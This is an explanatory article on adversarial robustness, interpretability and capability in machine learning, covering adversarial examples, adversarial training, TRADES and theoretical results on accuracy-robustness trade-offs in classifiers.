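# Robustness, Interpretability and Capability in Machine Learning: Conflict or Mutual Support?

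## What do robustness, interpretability and capability mean?

A robust machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. An interpretable model works in ways that people can understand. A capable model performs well on many tasks, or on hard ones. For more than a decade researchers have studied whether improving one of these properties worsens another, at first mostly in image classifiers (programs that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture) and later in language models too. Their findings seem to contradict each other, partly because each of the three terms covers several things that researchers measure separately.

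The standard illustration of poor robustness is a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of ordinary digital images. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Errors of this kind can be made with high confidence. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, show a picture that a model labels "pig" with 91% confidence and, after a similar change, "airliner" with 99%.

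Random noise of the same size would rarely do this. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), then moved every value in the direction that increased it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of those numbers, shifting each one by 0.007 in the harmful direction moves the output by about 1,050 times the size of an average weight. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the output by about three times the size of an average weight. GoogLeNet is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply.

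### Accuracy and robustness

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

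Suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and an attacker changes all three to produce (0.52, 0.19, 0.82). The changes are +0.02, −0.01 and +0.02, so the ℓ∞ norm is 0.02 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03. If the attacker instead raises only the first pixel, to 0.53, both norms are 0.03. An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 therefore permits both attacks, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 permits only the first.

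*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, fixed the budgets that most of the image literature uses. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, they are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 changes it by about 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

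Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change found within the budget. Computing the true worst case is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks, and an attack that misses an adversarial example makes the model look more robust than it is. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds, and old ones deserve suspicion. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. One published defence had 52.4% robust accuracy according to its developers, but AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.4% by restarting one of the four attacks 30 times.

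Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists both accuracies for 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

"Robustness" is also commonly used to mean performing well despite natural distribution shifts, which are differences between training and test data that arise without an attacker, such as blur, bad weather, or sketches in place of photographs. Researchers usually measure this kind of robustness by average accuracy on the shifted data, not worst-case accuracy. A model can be robust in one sense and not the other. Across 326 ImageNet models, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no significant correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to either image corruptions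 or changes of domain.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the expected loss L small on unaltered inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training replaces each input with its worst permitted version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

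The inner maximum is the attack: hold the model fixed and look for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training: adjust the model so that even this loss is low on average. One training step, as Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set it out in their MIT lecture notes, goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
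2. Search for the most damaging permitted change to each image, with the current parameters fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed images, and update the parameters to lower it.

The search in the second step normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the panda attack in small moves. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the attack took 7 moves of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so a pixel with value 120 could end anywhere between 112 and 128. The search starts at a random point in that range, moves the pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and moves again. If a move would take the pixel outside the range, the algorithm clips it to the nearest edge. Each move needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more, so one update takes roughly eight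 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Seven moves are not guaranteed to reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks seldom find a much higher loss.

### Three meanings of interpretability

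*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that describes a system's computations in terms a human can understand. This definition covers at least three largely unrelated properties.

Some models have readable saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how strongly the loss responds to it. Given a photo of an animal, the map traces the animal's outline on some models and looks like static on others. A readable map is not necessarily right, however. Earlier work had found that the attention maps of certain self-supervised models (networks that first learn from images without labels) line up closely with the objects in a picture. But when Hesse and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of images, they found that such models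 depended on the background more than ordinary classifiers did when only their last layer was trained on labels.

A model may instead have internal features that each represent one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets, so no single description fits them. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers often separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

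Or the model may rely on small circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce a given behaviour on its own, and one with few connections is easier to check than one with millions.

Progress on one of these properties may not bring progress on another. Pruning, which means removing connections a network can do without, makes circuits simpler, and in some cases it removes almost 99% of the weights with little loss of performance. But Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which the neurons left after pruning were no easier to interpret than before. Unlike accuracy, interpretability also has no agreed score. Hesse and colleagues compared models on nine qualities but left out explainability, because any score for it depends on the explanation method as well as the model.

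### Capability and benchmark scores

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a model can do. Accuracy on one benchmark is a proxy for capability, and sometimes a poor one, because which model is more capable can depend on the task. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 vision-language models, which match pictures to text descriptions, with standard classifiers built on the same kind of image network. The vision-language models scored lower on ImageNet (0.74 against 0.81), but they had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. They also kept essentially all of their accuracy on sketches and other unfamiliar image styles, while the standard models kept 56%.

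The same caution applies to losses in capability. If a robust classifier scores three points lower on ImageNet, whether it has become less useful for other tasks must be measured separately. The gap between benchmark scores and capability is even wider for language models, because people use one model for programming, translation and medical questions. The capability, money or time that developers give up to make a language model safe or aligned is usually called the alignment tax.

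### Where a conflict can come from

Suppose every robust model trained so far is less accurate than the best ordinary model. There are several possible explanations, and what could be done about the problem depends on which is right. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for a closely related problem, the vulnerability of all known classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. We can classify conflicts between accuracy and robustness in the same way.

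A conflict in the data distribution would remain even for a learner that knew the distribution perfectly. Suppose one-pixel images come from two equally common classes. Every image in class A has brightness 0.49, every image in class B has brightness 0.51, and an attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.02. A classifier that splits the classes at 0.50 is the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on a given data distribution. It has 100% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, since the attacker can push any image across the line. A classifier that always answers "A" has 50% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy here, and any that reaches 50% also has 50% standard accuracy.

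This example is crude, because a shifted A image looks exactly like a B image, and real budgets are meant to rule that out. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a subtler distribution with the same property. High accuracy on it depends on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Neither construction shows whether natural photographs have this property within the usual budgets, which is an empirical question.

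Too little data can produce the same symptom even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues describe a task from Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. On such a task, a developer who stops collecting data once standard accuracy looks good will get a fragile model.

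Limits on the model or on computation are another possibility. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Larger networks became both accurate and robust.

The limit can also be the difficulty of finding a good model. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, discuss a task in which each input is a string of bits whose first bit reveals the class. In one class the remaining bits are truly random, and in the other they come from a generator whose output nobody can efficiently tell from random without a secret key. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy. Once an attacker overwrites that bit, only someone with the key can do better than guessing, so a fast robust classifier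 exists but no efficient learner can find it. Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks in which every robust classifier is too slow to run. They doubt that the hard-to-learn kind occurs in practice, because they proved that any such task yields a basic building block of cryptography, and they would be very surprised to find one in ordinary image data.

Finally, the training method may be at fault. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks on images altered by one-step attacks like the one on the panda, with a large budget. The networks overfitted to that narrow set of images, did poorly on unaltered ones, and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD instead largely fixed the problem.

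Only a conflict in the data distribution is strictly fundamental, because it remains even with unlimited data, unlimited computation and the best possible algorithm. Even this conflict is specific to a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and it can disappear when ε is smaller. The other conflicts are contingent, but they can still be hard to remove, as when the learning problem is as hard as breaking a cipher.

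### Correlation across models and trade-offs at the frontier

Two properties can rise together across a collection of models and still trade off among the best of them. Here are five invented classifiers:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Does another model beat it on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | Yes |
| B | 72% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 92% | 50% | No |
| D | 89% | 58% | No |
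| E | 85% | 64% | No |

Across all five models, the correlation between standard and robust accuracy is about 0.91, so the more accurate models tend to be more robust. But among C, D and E, robust accuracy rises as standard accuracy falls. Going from C to D lowers standard accuracy by 3 points and raises robust accuracy by 8, and going from D to E lowers standard accuracy by 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 6. These three models form the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which one property cannot improve without the other getting worse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) applies the same concept to accuracy and adversarial robustness. In its terms, A and B are Pareto inefficient, and replacing B with C is a Pareto improvement.

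The correlation arises because A and B are worse models overall, perhaps because they are smaller or were trained on less data. Changes that improve such weak models tend to raise both numbers, and the trade-off appears only after the easy improvements have been made.

Real models behave in much the same way. Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness across their 326 models, and they present it as contrary to what Tsipras and colleagues had hypothesised. It does not refute that hypothesis, because a correlation across different models does not show what happens when a given model is trained for robustness. In the same study, 11 adversarially trained models had an average accuracy of 0.74, against 0.82 for their ordinarily trained counterparts, while their robustness score was 0.52 against 0.12. The score is accuracy under attack divided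 by standard accuracy, so 0.52 means that the models kept about half of their correct answers. This matched comparison is the one a developer needs when choosing a training method, because it shows how training a model for robustness affects its accuracy.

The matched pairs measure only the losses from adversarial training as people now practise it. A frontier drawn from existing models is also provisional. If somebody trained a model F with 93% standard and 66% robust accuracy, C, D and E would all fall off the frontier and the trade-off in the table would disappear. A model like F may be possible if the conflict comes from scarce data, small networks or poor training methods. If the conflict lies in the data distribution, there is a curve that no model can cross, and the open question is how close C, D and E already are to it.

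## When must a robust classifier be less accurate?

On some data distributions, a learner must choose between accuracy and robustness even with unlimited data and computation and a free choice of classifier. The conflict in these cases lies in the distribution itself. The standard example, from Tsipras and colleagues, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A distribution that forces a choice

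Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong: it equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak. It is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, so it is only slightly correlated with the label. In an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can shift every feature by up to ε.

In an example with d = 900, η = 0.1, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

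Now the attacker subtracts 0.2 from every weak feature when the label is +1, and adds 0.2 when the label is −1. The mean of the average moves from 0.1y to −0.1y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 but cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
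|---|---|---|
| Average of the 900 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Bayes classifier, using all 901 features | 99.95% | about 0.6% |

The Bayes classifier does little better under attack than the plain average, because it uses the strong feature only when the average is within about 0.016 of zero and otherwise relies on the average alone.

Perhaps some cleverer rule could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

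$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η. With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, one with 98% at most 38%, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature attains.

The proof uses mixed inputs, in which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features are drawn from the other. In 5% of unaltered examples, the input is mixed because the strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak features come from the right one. The attack makes the weak features follow the wrong class's distribution exactly. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the attacked input is therefore also mixed, and it is statistically identical to an unaltered mixed input from the other class. No classifier can distinguish the two. One that relies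 on the strong feature for mixed inputs classifies these attacked inputs correctly and the unaltered ones incorrectly, while relying on the weak features has the opposite result.

The limit of 19% follows from counting. A classifier that may err on 1% of unaltered examples can make all of those errors on the mixed ones, which are 5% of the data, so it can follow the strong feature on a fifth of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs are mixed, so it classifies a fifth of 95%, or 19%, correctly. In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the evidence points to the wrong class. Getting those right would require misclassifying ordinary examples, which would gain less accuracy under attack for the same number of errors.

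The result holds only if p is below 1, since a perfect strong feature would make the weak ones unnecessary, and only if the attack budget ε is large enough. With ε = 0.05, the average of the weak features still has a mean 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side of zero after the attack. A classifier that uses this average has a robust accuracy of 93.3%, so the conflict is mild.

For slightly more informative weak features (η ≥ 4/√d) and p of at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues showed that a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, so both accuracies equal p. On this distribution, a better training method could not recover the lost standard accuracy while keeping the classifier robust.

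### Errors near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface on which its answer changes from one class to another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this boundary to split robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

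Natural error, R_nat, is the share of inputs that the classifier f gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that f gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. In the worked example, the average of the weak features has a natural error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of about 99.7%. The strong feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

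Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is zero, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its error is 50% with or without an attack.

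The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict. Both terms are small whenever the boundary can run through regions with little data. A conflict arises when every accurate boundary passes close to many inputs.

The equation also suggests a way to train. Counts of errors jump between 0 and 1 and give gradient-based training nothing to follow, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with smooth substitutes. Their method, TRADES, minimises

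$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input x. The second compares the model's output on x with its output on x′, the altered input that changes the output most. Reducing this second term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The search for x′ does not use the true label, so training on this term can also use unlabelled images. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, TRADES has a parameter, 1/λ, that sets the weight on robustness.

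On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered a network's standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, the same change lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues took these results as confirmation of their theory. The results confirm that 1/λ works as intended, but they don't show that the conflict lies in the data distribution, because a network that was too small or trained on too few images could produce the same curve.

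### How far the result generalises

Tsipras and colleagues designed their distribution so that robustness and accuracy would conflict. Researchers have since proved that more general properties also produce this conflict, and in some of these cases the loss of accuracy is much smaller.

One such property is an imbalance between classes. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes that follow normal distributions of the same shape but with different means, and an attacker whose perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate, is also the most robust if the classes are equally common, but not if one is more common. More data, computation or model complexity cannot remove this difference.

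Their illustration uses means of +1 and −1, a budget of 0.5, and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. In one dimension, the Bayes classifier predicts "positive" when the input exceeds 0.69. Correctly classified negative inputs within the attacker's reach make up 5.7% of the data, and correctly classified positive inputs within reach make up 3.9%, so raising the threshold protects more inputs than it exposes. Raising it to 1.39, the most robust threshold, lowers standard accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. The exchange is roughly one point for one, far less steep than the 19 to 1 in the Tsipras example. The gain is also modest, since a classifier that always predicted "negative" would score 80% on both measures.

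*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) gives a condition that does not depend on a particular distribution. Robustness reduces accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that small changes in its input change its output only slightly. For classification, Bahmani proves that a classifier's standard error and robust error add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of its boundary. If every classifier with a standard error of 2% has 30% of the inputs that close to its boundary, then each of them has a robust error of at least 28%.

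Bahmani's theorem also covers regression, where a model predicts a number. Suppose the true value is a weighted sum of independent inputs with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector. When that shift is much larger than σ, no predictor of this kind can stay close to the lowest possible error both with and without an attack, unless the noise is large compared with the signal. For example, if the weight vector has length 10 and σ is 0.5, this conflict arises at budgets well above 0.05.

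*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent result, which covers classifiers of any shape. It proves that, for the worst distributions in a broad class, even a learner who knows the distribution exactly has a higher robust error than the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. The reason resembles the striped example. Suppose one label is slightly more likely in a thin strip of inputs, and the other label is more likely on both sides. A classifier that ignores the strip makes ordinary errors inside it, while one that marks it out creates boundaries that an attacker can push inputs across. When label probabilities change at a bounded rate, ignoring a strip of width h adds error proportional to h², and marking it out adds error proportional to the attacker's budget ε. Ignoring strips much narrower than √ε therefore gives a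 lower robust error.

The total loss of accuracy grows with ε at a rate that depends on how much of the data lies where the labels are almost equally likely. In some cases the loss is proportional to ε, and in others to a fractional power such as ε^(3/4), which is much larger when ε is small. Zhang, Peng and Yang also found that at some budgets no method can learn as fast as possible for both ordinary and robust error.

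Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about small attack budgets. They assumed that the balance between the two labels shifts at a steady rate across the Bayes boundary, which rules out arbitrarily thin strips. The boundary of the best robust classifier then lies within a distance proportional to ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and proportional to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with earlier impossibility results, which they say apply only to simple classifiers such as linear ones. They are wrong about Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues bound how far the boundary moves, with constants that depend on the distribution, but not how many inputs lie near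 it. In the Tsipras example, nearly all inputs are within the attacker's reach of the boundary.

The conflict also extends beyond conventional classifiers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) establishes the same kind of trade-off for simplified transformers that infer a classification task from examples in their input. The trade-off persists even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

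None of these theorems is about photographs. Bahmani himself warns against generalising from closely analysed models, because in most of them a simple predictor, such as a linear one, is nearly optimal.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

A conflict between accuracy and robustness would be easy to explain if images of different classes could be almost identical. To check this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, took every training image in four datasets and found the nearest training image, in ℓ∞ distance, with a different label. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training set.

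| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad classes such as "dog") | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. To turn a CIFAR-10 training image into any training image of another class, an attacker would have to change some pixel value by at least 0.212, or about 54 steps on the 256-step scale. Attacks are usually limited to 8 steps. The figures exclude a handful of bad examples. Three of SVHN's 73,257 training images were removed because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

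The threshold is twice the attack budget, ε, because an attack can move both images towards each other. If they start more than 2ε apart, no permitted changes can make them meet. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated by more than this, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust. For example, a CIFAR-10 training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. After an attack with a budget of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so it is still classified correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

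Their measurements rule out the explanation that applied to the one-pixel images, where the attacker could turn an image of one class into an image of another. Apart from the bad examples, the attacker cannot do this in these datasets. A classifier with 100% standard and 100% robust accuracy exists for this finite collection of images.

The theorem, however, concerns every image that each class could produce, and the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any very similar images from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible there.

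That argument is weaker than it looks, because data from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples drawn with the numbers used above, two examples with different labels differ in 900 noisy features, and at least one of those differences is almost always large. The closest pair with different labels will almost certainly be more than 3 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while the test requires a separation of only 0.4. A classifier that had memorised the sample would be perfectly accurate and robust on it, but on fresh examples the theorem still limits any classifier with 99% standard accuracy to 19% robust accuracy.

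In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, sampled points are usually far apart even when the distributions that produced them overlap heavily. Separation in a sample therefore cannot show that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images. The comparison with the Tsipras distribution shows only that this measurement could not detect a conflict between accuracy and robustness, not that images contain one.

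Other evidence from Yang and colleagues bears more directly on current models. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, and its accuracy under attack was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from a failure to generalise from finite data, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same diagnosis. With one TRADES setting on SVHN, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised standard accuracy from about 92% to 94% and accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%. The network without dropout had therefore not reached any fundamental limit, though one may still exist at higher accuracy.

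### Data with few underlying dimensions

Any claim about new images needs an assumption about the distribution that produces them. A plausible assumption is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values.

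Javanmard and Mehrabi modelled such data with k hidden variables that determine all d visible features. In their first model, the hidden variables of each class follow a normal distribution, and a matrix W turns them into features. They proved that the boundary error of the Bayes classifier shrinks to zero if W stretches every hidden direction strongly enough relative to the attacker's budget. The most accurate classifier is then nearly as robust as any classifier can be.

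To see why, suppose the features are linear in the hidden variables, each feature has variance 1 within a class, and W stretches all k hidden directions equally. Changing a hidden variable by one unit then moves the features by √(d/k) in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker who can change the features by at most ε in that norm can therefore shift the hidden variables by at most ε√(k/d), and the classifier can ignore any change that doesn't correspond to such a shift. The proof gives a boundary error of at most about 0.4·ε·√(k/d). With ε = 1 and 100 features per hidden variable, the bound is about 4%.

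The Tsipras distribution also spreads information about the label over many features, but there the attacker succeeds because each of the 900 weak features has its own noise. The data therefore fill all 900 dimensions, and a small shift in every feature makes an input look just like one from the other class. In the latent model, the noise affects only the k hidden variables, so most small shifts produce points that no real input could occupy.

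The limit on boundary error depends heavily on the choice of norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature at once, so the total ℓ2 distance it can cover grows with √d. In the simple case above, the limit becomes about 0.4·ε·√k, which no longer depends on the number of features, because extra features help the attacker as much as they help the classifier. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for the ℓ∞ budgets common in image research than for ℓ2 budgets, although the true boundary error may be well below the limit.

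Low-dimensional data do not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that uses a single feature, whose boundary error stays above a fixed level however large d becomes. But they also proved that, in the linear version of the model, adversarial training of a linear classifier drives its boundary error to zero under the same condition on W, without prior knowledge of the hidden structure.

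They also tested the idea on artificial digits, which they generated by fitting statistical models with a chosen number of hidden dimensions to MNIST zeros and sixes. Because they knew the models, they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly, and they then attacked it. For one sample image at each setting, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier was 22.6 with 1 hidden dimension, 11 with 10 and 7 with 100. This decrease fits the theory, but the figures probably overstate the robustness. The attacks were designed to fool a separately trained neural network, and an attack aimed at the Bayes classifier itself might succeed with smaller changes.

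Human vision also suggests that robustness and accuracy are compatible for natural images, since people recognise objects accurately even after small changes to the pixels. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore suggests that a classifier can be robust at human levels of accuracy, but doesn't show whether it can be robust at higher levels.

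## Can more data or larger models remove the conflict?

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it because there are too few examples, the model is too simple to represent it, or the search is too hard. Theorists have built tasks that isolate each obstacle, and some obstacles have known remedies.

### How many more examples robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with d features. Each feature has its own mean, of typical size 1, which changes sign with the class, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. A classifier that used the true means as weights would be both accurate and robust. But the means are unknown, so the learner has to estimate them by averaging n labelled examples, after reversing the signs of those from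 class −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 features with means of +1 or −1, σ is 5, and an ℓ∞ attacker has a budget ε of 0.5.

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 1 example | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| Estimated from 10 examples | almost 100% | about 99.6% |
| True means | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on an unaltered input, because the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 weighted features, leaving a signal of about 10,000. But the attacker can exploit every weight, including its noise. The weights have an average size of about 4, so shifting each feature by 0.5 can move the total by about 20,000, twice the signal. With ten examples, the average size falls to about 1.5, and the attacker can move the total by only about 7,500, which is less than the signal.

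Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy even if the noise σ grows with the number of features d, in proportion to d^(1/4), because the extra features make up for the extra noise. Under an attack of size ε, the extra features no longer make up for it, because each weight must be reasonably accurate by itself. That takes a number of examples proportional to ε²σ², or ε²√d.

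No learning algorithm can do much better with only a few examples. The best estimate of each mean is then close to zero, so an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input without exceeding the perturbation limit. An algorithm trained on only those examples cannot tell the altered inputs of the two classes apart, so its robust accuracy is about 50%.

Robustness requires extra examples here because the task is unusually easy without an attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that on the hardest data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. In both cases the number is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers the VC dimension is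 about d. Some distributions therefore require about d examples even without an attacker, which is more than the roughly √d that the task from Schmidt and colleagues requires with an attacker.

The guarantee does not cover ordinary adversarial training, because on some tasks a single adversarially trained model can fail however much data it has. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many models on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote. One model may fail on some permitted change to a new input, but different models fail on different changes, so the majority can be right on all of them. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) uses a similar vote and proves that, for some families with a VC dimension of 10, any method that relies on such training runs needs at least 2,047 of them, even with unlimited examples. For many familiar families,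 including linear classifiers, far fewer are enough.

A weaker robustness goal can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes families of models for which learning to resist all but a small share of perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

### When correct extra data makes a model worse

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct labels. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can increase the error on unaltered inputs even when the true rule is itself robust.

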